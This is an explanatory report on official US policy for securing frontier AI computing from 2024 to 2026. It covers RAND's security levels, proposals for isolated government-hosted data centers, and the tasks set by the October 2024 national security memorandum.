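# Secure Frontier Computing in Official US Policy, 2024–2026

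## What secure frontier compute means and which official documents bind

Secure frontier compute means computing facilities that can train or run frontier AI and can withstand attempts by capable states to steal from or sabotage them. Frontier AI means models that are among the most capable of their time. In the United States, most such models are built in private data centers that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own or rent. From 2024, researchers and policy groups urged the federal government to ensure that these facilities could withstand the strongest foreign intelligence services, and some wanted the government to host or run the work itself. Parts of those proposals later appeared in official documents, which differ greatly in what they can require anyone to do.

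The threshold for "frontier" moves with the state of the art. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), known as Executive Order 14141, defines a frontier AI data center as one that a developer could use, within a reasonable time, to produce a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art, in either performance or the computing power used to develop it. A data center can therefore lose frontier status as the industry advances, even if the facility itself stays the same.

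### Model weights

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model produces the outputs its developers want. The weights are stored in computer files, so someone can carry them away on a disk or send them over a network.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND that shaped much of the later debate, focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the chips, the data and the research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit,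 and may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. At RAND's price, the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, but they give an idea of how much a thief would save.

The developer also can't supervise how a thief uses a stolen model. A company that sells access to a model can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't recall the copy. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

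The size of frontier model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect. They take up terabytes, so a security team can watch for large transfers or limit the connection's speed, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. RAND saw no further value in guarding particular copies of a model's weights once the developer had deliberately published them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with engineers from AI companies, would protect more than model weights. It also covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. A state might also prefer to corrupt a model or stop a training run rather than copy anything, so a facility that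 is well defended against theft can still be vulnerable to sabotage.

### Training and deployment

Training produces a model, and deployment runs it for users. Both need data centers full of specialized chips, often the same data centers, but they expose the model's weights in different ways.

A training cluster is used by the developer's staff, not by customers. Its heaviest traffic runs between its own chips, which constantly exchange updates to the weights. In principle the operator can cut the cluster off from outside networks, though this makes it less convenient to use. Reliability is a separate concern. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the federal standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks.

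A deployment site must promptly answer requests that strangers send over the internet at all hours, so the machines that hold the model weights need some connection to the outside. Guo and Tomlinson describe a gateway that receives these requests and routes them to the right servers. They give it as one reason the outward-facing part of an AI data center faces greater risks than that of a traditional supercomputer. Attackers can send inputs crafted to hijack the model's behavior, or flood it with requests that take a lot of computing to answer.

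Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's five security levels, is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. It calls for weights to be kept on a completely isolated network "except for production use". For models in production, RAND said more research was necessary before an organization could both serve customers and meet the standard. An isolated training site therefore protects a commercial model only until release. After that, another copy is held somewhere more exposed, and RAND warned that one less secure copy can undo the protection of all the others.

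The two jobs are not cleanly separated. Training needs outside data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a robust way to screen it for hidden attacks. Developers also deploy models internally for their own research, and the task force's main case is a company whose AI systems are close to doing all of its AI research. Such a company may gain more from using the finished model internally than from selling it, and it can run the model on the isolated network where it was trained.

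When an agency installs a commercial model on a classified network, it protects only the installed copy. The developer's original and the next model already in training stay wherever the developer keeps them.

### What classified-grade isolation consists of

Classified-grade isolation is the mix of network separation, guarded rooms and cleared staff that the government uses for secret information.

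An air gap separates a computer system from outside networks. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets common rules for the government's most sensitive computers, defines it as an interface with no physical connection and no automated transfer. Data can therefore cross only when a person moves it, for example on a drive.

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a secure room for classified work. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that agencies restrict to specially approved readers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires anyone who stores, processes, uses or discusses it to do so in an accredited SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency, or a delegate, accredits the room. The agency head may also grant waivers for a documented mission need, or delegate that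 power to an official who does not accredit SCIFs.

A personnel clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) notes that both federal employees and contractors can hold one, and that it does not by itself give access to any classified information. The Congressional Research Service also explains that only a federal agency can grant a clearance, generally only after a background investigation.

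Accreditation is the formal decision to let a classified system run, made by a responsible official who reviews the safeguards and declares the remaining risk acceptable. The Committee on National Security Systems now prefers the term "authorization to operate". Computers need their own approval, separate from that of the room that houses them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 703* refers anyone handling compartmented intelligence to one directive for physical security and another for information systems.

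A private AI company cannot adopt this system unchanged. It can build the same facilities and disconnect the same cables, but it cannot grant its employees security clearances. Nor are a commercial model's weights normally classified, since classification covers information the government owns, produces or controls. Thiergart and colleagues replace the government accreditor with the company's chief security officer or site security manager, and clearances with five levels of private vetting. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough against the attackers they consider.

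### Who must obey which document

Two rules of American government explain most of the differences between official documents. The President can instruct executive agencies but generally needs a statute to command a private company, and only Congress can release money from the Treasury.

| Document | Who must obey | Who can cancel it | Does it bring money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission recommendation | Nobody; Congress may act on it or ignore it | Nobody needs to; it lapses if Congress does nothing | No |
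| National security memorandum | The executive agencies it instructs | The sitting President | No; agencies use funds they already have |
| Executive order | The executive agencies it instructs, and private parties only where a statute gives the President power over them | The sitting President; courts can block it | No; agencies use funds they already have |
| Policy plan | Nobody by law; agencies treat it as White House direction | The administration that wrote it, or a later one | No, though it may steer existing funds |
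| NIST guidance | Civilian agencies, so far as law or White House budget policy requires; companies choose | NIST, by revising or withdrawing it | No |
| Statute | Whomever its text names, companies included | Congress, by passing another law; courts can strike it down | Only if Congress also appropriates the funds |
| Lease or procurement term | The parties that sign | The parties, on the contract's own terms | A lease usually earns the government rent; a purchase pays the company from appropriated funds |

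A national security memorandum and an executive order have much the same legal weight. The practical difference is that executive orders normally appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while a memorandum need not, and parts of it may stay secret. Either can impose requirements on companies by drawing on authority in a statute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to direct the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order, including this instruction, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

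How firmly a document binds also depends on its wording. Executive Order 14141 told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to identify at least three sites for AI data centers by February 28, 2025, but the words "if possible" allowed them to fall short. If they had missed the deadline, an affected company would probably have had no remedy, because executive orders almost always include a clause that denies outsiders any right to sue over them.

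The *2025 AI Action Plan* is even less binding. It lists its measures under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and although many of them name a lead agency, an official who drops one breaks no law. The official may face pressure from the White House, but only for as long as the White House cares about the measure.

A statute can order a department to do something without funding it. An authorization act, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act, can impose the requirement and set a ceiling on what the department may spend. The money usually comes from a separate appropriations act, and Congress may provide less than the ceiling or nothing.

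Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft states that organizations outside government may use it voluntarily, and that NIST's standards and guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. These systems are government computers for intelligence, military or classified work. The strictest federal rules come from the Committee on National Security Systems and extend to contractors who handle the government's protected information or who operate or connect to its national security systems.

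Most of these documents do not bind a company that trains a commercial model on its own account and in its own building. NIST's advice is optional, and the rules for classified systems do not apply. Binding such a company requires new legislation from Congress, an existing statute that gives the President the power, or security terms in a government contract that the company chooses to sign.

Contracts can outlast presidential directives. A signed lease ordinarily remains in force after the order that prompted it is revoked, and the government can enforce its terms as a landlord. But lease terms cover the leased site, and purchase terms usually cover the service the government buys, so neither automatically applies to other sites where the same company trains its models.

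Each of these documents needs checking for more than its legal form. It matters whether the document covers frontier training, which attacker the facility must withstand, whether isolation is required, and whether anyone vets the staff. It also matters what the state funds, hosts or runs, and whether the document binds anyone, with funding and a date attached.

### The agencies

The Department of Defense runs the military's networks and holds a great deal of land. A September 2025 executive order gave it the additional title "Department of War" without changing its statutory name, and official papers have used both since then. The Department of Energy owns the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. It also has land, and under Executive Order 14141 both departments could lease sites for private AI data centers.

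The Department of Commerce matters mainly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards and guidance for civilian federal systems. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with AI developers for testing their models. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. The Action Plan assigns CAISI work on evaluating models. CAISI, where Tomlinson works, produced the data center draft jointly with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, where Guo works.

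The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own. It provides the secretariat for the Committee on National Security Systems. Its Artificial Intelligence Security Center released joint guidance in May 2025 on securing the data that developers use to train and operate AI systems, according to the trade site Dataversity.

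### Main federal documents by date

- **October 24, 2024:** National Security Memorandum 25, on AI and national security.
- **November 19, 2024:** Annual report to Congress of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.
- **January 14, 2025:** Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure and federal sites.
- **July 23, 2025:** America's AI Action Plan.
- **July 23, 2025:** Executive Order 14318, on data center permitting, which revoked Executive Order 14141.
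- **November 24, 2025:** Executive Order 14363, on the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program for AI in science.
- **December 18, 2025:** National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026.
- **July 27, 2026:** NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, open for comment until September 25.

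## What the advocates asked the government to build

In proposals published in 2024 and 2025, advocates made three demands that people often confuse. The most modest is that private AI companies improve the security of their own buildings, networks and staff, with some government help. A bigger demand is that the government host private computing clusters on federal sites that it secures. The biggest is that the government direct the development of the most advanced AI.

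A government can meet one of these demands and ignore the others. An agency could lease federal land to an AI company and require only ordinary security. Congress could pay for a national project with poor security. A company could build an extremely secure data center on its own land with its own money, though none of the advocates expected the market to produce one.

### Raising security at private labs

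The advocates mostly measure security on the scale RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and 14 people from frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and assessed how feasible each was for five categories of attacker. Each security level on the scale is meant to stop one category of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

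| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access limits, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups and hostile insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
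| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staff integrity tests, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority the attacker places on stealing the weights. SL4 addresses operations that the leading agencies can each run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 addresses the few that a top state prioritizes most. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously. It says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

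Much of SL5 involves giving up conveniences. Nobody may handle the weights unsupervised, and the operator disables most of the machines' means of communication in hardware. Engineers add noise and time delays so that an eavesdropper can't learn anything from stray signals. Software and hardware must come from in-house teams or an extremely reliable supplier. Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical fault that has stopped production. RAND also wants protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret compartmented intelligence.

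RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would withstand any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. Given this disagreement, a company could carry out every measure on the SL5 list and still not know whether it was safe.

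RAND addressed the report's measures to AI companies and asked nothing specific of the government, whose actions were outside the report's scope. It also left open which models need which level. Other people used the report's scale to make demands.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, released his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. He thought it realistic that companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He argued that work on securing the model weights had to start at once because it would take years. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that this timetable rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI is further off, the case for immediate emergency measures is weaker, although the weights still need protecting.

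In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner prioritizes protecting algorithmic secrets, the research discoveries that make training work or make it cheaper, over protecting model weights. He estimated that stealing these secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He wrote that thousands of people had access to them, though only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He thought companies could fix some of this on their own, since trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could reveal in an hour's conversation.

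An air gap does little to protect algorithmic insights, so a company could secure its weights at SL5 and still lose the method used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the 2024 report, points out that an insight may be spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass it on in a brief conversation. RAND therefore drew up a parallel set of five security levels for insights and listed 44 ways to steal them.

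Against a full Chinese espionage effort, Aschenbrenner wanted much more than ordinary corporate secrecy:

- fully air-gapped data centers, guarded like the most secure military bases
- all research staff working in SCIFs, the government's secure rooms
- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the company
- sign-off by several people before anyone runs code
- regular test attacks by the NSA or a similar agency.

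He wanted the same protection for the clusters that run finished models, whereas RAND had exempted production use. He argued that these clusters will probably be larger than the training clusters and that companies will use them to run automated AI researchers. Isolation would cut them off from paying customers, and he expected most civilian uses to wait until the country had got through a dangerous first period. That delay would be very expensive for companies that depend on selling access.

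Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 RAND report, wrote a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan nonprofit that works on innovation policy (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, given to a House subcommittee). Nevo proposed that the government run a national "sprint" towards SL5 over two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the agencies in five areas: software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations.

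For software, the NSA would share methods for auditing the code that AI companies depend on, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to rewrite insecure parts and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. For hardware, the government would share anti-tamper technology, including some it has not yet released, and the Commerce Department would trace components from factory to data center. Two federal security agencies would design screening for AI staff with sensitive access. Nevo conceded that the screening might need exemptions from employment law, and cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

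The plan for security operations, the most aggressive of the five, would have the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter as an exercise. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and companies would have to fix the critical problems quickly. Nevo doesn't name the law that would let agencies impose this on a private company. He says only that the government might require, reward or permit the use of the new tools, depending on need.

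Nevo made a standard market-failure argument for public money. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. He pointed to Google DeepMind, whose plan at the time went no higher than SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't cover attacks by insiders, crime syndicates or states.

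Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, add the threat of sabotage, which RAND's scale leaves out. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and they say they interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months. In November 2024, they and former special forces operators toured an AI data center that had cost about $2 billion. One operator estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

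The operators are anonymous and the published version blacks out their methods, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The same problem affects the claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite, such as a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets, prove that espionage happens, but not that every lab has lost its secrets.

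Harris and Harris's supply chain example is the baseboard management controller, a small server chip that monitors temperature and power. It runs even when the server is off, and it can read the low-level software that starts the machine. They say one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips, which would make it an excellent target for Chinese intelligence. They want a domestic replacement, with government purchase guarantees to create demand.

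A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is control of every component from the mine to installation. They accept that nobody will achieve this soon, and suggest instead security good enough that the United States can identify who attacked and threaten to retaliate. The threat might deter sabotage, but it would not recover a stolen model.

### Hosting frontier computing on federal sites

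The Institute for Progress has also argued for federal zones for AI computing with security conditions attached. Zones give the government leverage, because a company that badly wants land and electricity may accept security requirements that it would fight if they were imposed by regulation. But a government in a hurry to get data centers built may not ask for much security in return.

In his sprint essay, Nevo wanted the government to own the most secure sites. He argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state. His plan has three stages:

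1. CAISI, the Defense Department and the Energy Department study what an SL5 data center would require and whether they could convert existing buildings.
2. Defense or Energy sponsors small pilot facilities, which run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch.
3. Defense or Energy leads the construction of full-scale facilities, at a cost of "tens of billions" of dollars.

The government would own the finished sites and operate them through public-private partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. This would give it a larger role than hosting, in which the tenant normally runs the building.

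The pilots would serve government customers and test the design before anyone pays for the full version. They would also provide emergency secure housing for models found after training to be dangerous if stolen. Moving a model there would be too late if someone had already copied its weights during training at a less secure site.

Harris and Harris also wanted prototypes, but much smaller ones. They suggested starting with a single AI chip, or a group of eight, which a team could build, attack and repair before scaling up. They expected some prototypes to fail and wanted funders to tolerate that, as venture capitalists do. But they also warned that the country might need to start building a fully secure data center of about a gigawatt within months. That is hard to reconcile with their estimate that moving the supply chains to America or its allies would take years.

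### A project that the state directs

Aschenbrenner did not think private companies could ever secure AGI against China on their own. *Situational Awareness* cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that, even after a private crash program, China could probably steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent. The security case for a state project relies heavily on this one person's guess. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the government's record is imperfect. His list of successful spying operations includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from federal systems.

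*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In this scenario, the government would form a joint venture with AI labs and cloud providers rather than seize the companies, perhaps through contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location.

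Aschenbrenner's reasons went beyond security. He also thought that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that commercial competition would push companies to skip safety work. He called his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but he also called the project the only sane option and said an earlier start would be better, so it's fair to read the chapter as advocacy too. Two years after the essay came out, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found no such project and marked the prediction as still open.

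Harris and Harris took up the practical questions that Aschenbrenner left for later. They suggested that the Energy Department oversee any national project, because it has experience with infrastructure, nuclear security and supercomputers. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage frontier AI research day to day. The department would therefore supervise security, control of the AI and the chain of command at a high level, while private labs did the technical work.

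Harris and Harris proposed dividing the funding the same way. Private investors would keep paying for AI capabilities in return for a share of the profits from models that are safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, ideally with funds that don't expire at the end of the fiscal year. They thought a national project would cost significantly more each year than the roughly $300 billion that large cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, an amount equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

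The advocates' plan also includes offensive operations. They argue that defenses alone can't protect a national project and that American agencies should disrupt China's AI programs from the start. They accept that this could escalate, but say a race among private companies to build superintelligence would provoke China anyway. Critics of a state project counter that announcing one would itself speed up an arms race.

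### The cost of isolation

Isolation slows work because researchers on an isolated network can't freely download software, share results or connect from home, and someone must approve every transfer of data. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security against states would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". This is a problem for people who want tight security because they worry about dangerous AI, since the same measures would slow the research meant to make AI safe.

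RAND's experts disagreed about these drawbacks. Some said the weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on how much data a system may send out. Some thought the limits would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it. RAND suggested that better interfaces could ease the conflict over access, because researchers can often use a model without being able to read all its weights.

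Aschenbrenner addressed the objection that tighter security would slow the labs down. He argued that if every American lab accepted a 10 percent slowdown, the country would still move at 90 percent of its pace, and that progress would all be an advantage over China. If the labs refused and China stole everything at once, the country would have no advantage. A single lab might still refuse because its American competitors would overtake it if it slowed down alone, so he thought a requirement on every lab could solve the problem.

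Extra security pays off if *s* × *r* is greater than *u*, where *s* is the share of its speed that a lab keeps after securing itself, *r* is the share of its advances that it then keeps from rivals, and *u* is the share it would have kept from them without the extra security. Aschenbrenner in effect sets *s* at 0.9, *r* at 1 and *u* at 0, and with those values the security clearly pays off. If full isolation halves the lab's speed and still lets a tenth of its advances leak, *s* × *r* is 0.45, and a less secure lab that keeps half its advances from rivals does slightly better, at 0.5. Nobody has published good measurements of any of the three numbers for a frontier lab.

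The effect of a slowdown also depends on the size of the American lead. Over a year, a 10 percent slowdown would set American developers back a little over five weeks, and a 50 percent slowdown would set them back six months. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts the best Chinese open models roughly three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. On those figures, the United States could stay ahead with the small slowdown, but not for long with the large one. The narrow gap could mean that secrets have been leaking, as Aschenbrenner feared. But the scorecard also credits the Chinese developers with innovation in model design, and to that extent better security at American labs would not have widened the gap.

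Aschenbrenner's other reply doesn't depend on precise numbers. He expected the government to demand extreme security eventually, and thought labs would lose far more time introducing it all at once than building it up in stages. Developers could practice on isolated clusters while mistakes would still do little harm.

Nevo tried to avoid the trade-off by asking for "optionality". The government would develop the tools and designs for SL5 now, and companies or agencies would adopt them only if AI became important enough to justify doing so. Research on secure hardware doesn't slow anyone's training run, so this proposal is the easiest to defend politically. But the tools and designs protect nothing until someone uses them. Officials would have to notice that a model had become critical, then move or secure it before a foreign intelligence service stole it.

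Harris and Harris were less willing to put off security. They argued that it has to come before speed, because progress at a lab China has penetrated may help China as much as the United States. But they also said a project must balance security against the pace of development, and they didn't say how much delay would be too much.

### Six questions for every document

The same six questions can test a proposal and an official document. The table answers them for the four most detailed texts.

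| Question | RAND | Aschenbrenner | Nevo | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Yes, along with research and deployment | Yes, with equal security for deployment | Not in the pilots; full-scale sites come later | Yes, in a new, purpose-built data center |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | Depends on the level; top states at SL5 | China at full effort | The most capable states, when the need arises | China and other states, including saboteurs |
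| Is isolation required? | Yes at SL5, except for production use | Yes, a full air gap | Yes for the most sensitive access | Yes, through SL5 |
| Are staff vetted? | Insider program from SL3, integrity tests from SL4 | Clearances and constant monitoring | Screening designed by federal agencies | Insiders are a central concern |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | Nothing specified | A joint venture with the labs, paid for by Congress | Research, test attacks and government-owned sites | Oversight, security and control of the AI |
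| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | No | No; predicts trillions of dollars and a start by 2027 or 2028 | No; tens of billions for sites, two to three years for the sprint | No; over $300 billion a year, mostly private |

The last row is the easiest test for advocates, who can name any sum and date without having to find the money, and the hardest for official documents. An official document can also do well on one row and badly on the next, for example by promising a very secure data center that handles only the government's own work and is never used to train a frontier model.

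### Resemblance and influence

An official text may resemble one of these proposals without having been influenced by it. Comparing the two texts is enough to establish resemblance but not influence, which requires evidence about how officials wrote theirs.

The best evidence that an advocate influenced a policy document is a citation in the document or a statement by someone who helped draft it. Both need some care, since an official can add a citation to support a decision already made, and a former official may exaggerate a friend's role. If an advocate sent the agency a proposal and the final text repeats an unusual feature of it, such as RAND's numbered levels, coincidence is less likely. A general phrase like "secure data centers" is very weak evidence, because dozens of people were using it.

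Ideas also moved from officials to advocates. RAND thanks Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, for her contributions. It says the experts it consulted did not necessarily endorse its conclusions. Still, if a White House document from that period resembles RAND's work, the officials may have been expressing views they already held.

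The idea of a government project is also hard to trace to a single source. Harris and Harris report that a lab researcher urged them to recommend nationalization while they were working on a report published in March 2024, before *Situational Awareness* appeared. They credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream, but people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. An official who later proposed something similar could have got it from any of these sources.

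Nevo refers to CAISI by the name it received in June 2025, so he finished the published version of his essay either less than two months before the AI Action Plan of July 23 or after it. The published version therefore had little or no time to influence the plan, although officials could have seen an earlier draft or taken the same ideas from RAND's report.

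## The October 2024 national security memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, was the first national security memorandum on AI. President Biden signed it on October 24, 2024. He had commissioned it a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, before RAND published its security levels and Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. Most of the public text consists of instructions to federal agencies on adopting commercial AI for military and intelligence work, and a smaller part covers protecting the companies that build it. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

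In a speech that day, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Biden's national security adviser stressed that private companies, not the government, were leading the development of AI (Sullivan, 2024). He thought it was good that taxpayers didn't have to pay the full cost of training. An administration with that view was unlikely to ask Congress for the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner had predicted.

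NSM-25's description of what needs protecting is close to RAND's. It defines "critical technical artifacts" as information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use a model. This includes model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. But the memorandum does not include any of RAND's security levels or cite any advocate.

### The tasks and their deadlines

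Every task below begins with "shall", so how firmly it binds an agency depends on the verb that follows and on any qualifiers. An agency that must "consider" something can comply by thinking about it and deciding against it. The calendar dates are counted from the day Biden signed the memorandum.

| Responsible body | What it "shall" do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | "Review" intelligence priorities and "make recommendations" | 90 days (January 22, 2025) |
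| ODNI, with other agencies | "Identify" critical points in the AI supply chain and list how foreign actors could attack them | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| The same agencies | "Take all steps, as appropriate" to reduce those risks | None; ongoing |
| Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | "Consider", as appropriate, whether a deal exposes AI secrets | None |
| Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies | "Consider" large-scale AI when planning, building or renovating computing facilities | None |
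| The same agencies | "Design and build" facilities that can use frontier AI, "where appropriate" | None |
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | "Pursue" voluntary tests of at least two frontier models | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
| NSA | "Develop" the ability to run classified tests for cyber threats | 120 days (February 21, 2025) |
| Energy | "Seek to develop" the ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks | 120 days (February 21, 2025) |
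| Director of the NSA | "Issue" minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems | 150 days (March 23, 2025) |

### Protecting the industry from foreign intelligence

NSM-25 makes it government policy to protect the AI industry's intellectual property and "related infrastructure" from foreign intelligence services, and to help private organizations where necessary. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them cheaply.

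The public instructions under this policy are modest. White House and intelligence staff had 90 days to review the documents that set out what intelligence agencies should collect. They then had to recommend changes that would help the agencies detect threats to AI developers and chipmakers. The text doesn't require anyone to adopt the recommendations.

Officials described stronger measures. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), the memorandum itself made collection on competitors' operations against the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. Sullivan repeated both claims and said the new priority would bring more money and staff.

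Neither instruction appears in the public text. They may be in the annex, which an unnamed official in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) described as mainly about adversary threats. The government has good reasons to keep collection priorities secret, but an AI company reading the public version can't tell whether agencies must offer it help, or what kind.

The supply chain task covers disruption as well as theft, so it includes sabotage. It calls for a list of weak points, which is a sensible first step towards the trusted components that Nevo and the Harrises later wanted, but it provides no money to make them.

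The Committee on Foreign Investment, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, is the only body in the table with real power over private companies in this area. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the President can block one. Biden told it to watch for access to weights and also to training techniques and algorithmic improvements, the secrets that worried Aschenbrenner most. This does not protect against a spy who steals those secrets without buying a stake in the company.

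### AI in government computing facilities

The construction instruction covers facilities for "relevant scientific research domains and intelligence analysis". It does not specify a number of sites or a computing capacity. New facilities must follow an existing federal strategy for keeping essential government functions running in an emergency, but the instruction does not require an air gap or protection against a particular attacker.

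The memorandum doesn't require the agencies to train frontier models. A facility with only enough chips to run an already trained commercial model could count as "capable of harnessing frontier AI".

Frontier-scale training does come up in a separate task for the Energy Department, which had 180 days to launch a pilot project on "federated" AI. In a federated system, computers or data at separate sites work together without everything moving to one place. The department had to evaluate performance and efficiency, but the task doesn't mention security. This is a significant gap because spreading a training run over several sites gives the operator more buildings and connections to defend.

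Biden told the White House chief of staff's office to "coordinate" efforts to speed up permits and incentives for private data centers. CSIS reads that verb as a tacit admission that Congress and state and local governments hold much of the authority over budgets and permits. NSM-25 provides no funding, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". Sullivan said the administration wanted to work with Congress on funding.

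### The Commerce Department's tests

NSM-25 assigned the Commerce Department to find out what AI models can do. The department's AI Safety Institute became the government's primary contact for developers who volunteer their models for testing, before or after release. The memorandum called for tests of two unreleased models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer could decline. The tests had to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, or carry out malicious acts by itself, but not whether a foreign agency could steal it.

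A test showing that a model can help someone build a weapon also indicates how much damage a thief could do with it. Such results would help officials decide which models to protect at SL5, a question RAND left open. NSM-25 doesn't use test results this way, and a worrying result triggers no security requirement. The institute passes its findings and recommendations to the developer.

For the nuclear-risk tests, the Energy Department had to develop secure computing infrastructure for classified work, along with the technical and legal means to move companies' proprietary models there quickly and securely. It also had 270 days to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests. A company's frontier model could therefore enter a classified government facility, but only as a copy sent for testing.

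### Where the protection of labs stops

NSM-25 instructs the Defense Department, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to publish unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities, including best practices for training and deployment, "where appropriate". This is the closest the memorandum comes to security advice for labs. The instruction has no deadline, and companies don't have to follow the guidance.

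Biden was much firmer about the government's own systems, requiring agencies to implement the NSA director's cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems, including any commercial models they installed there.

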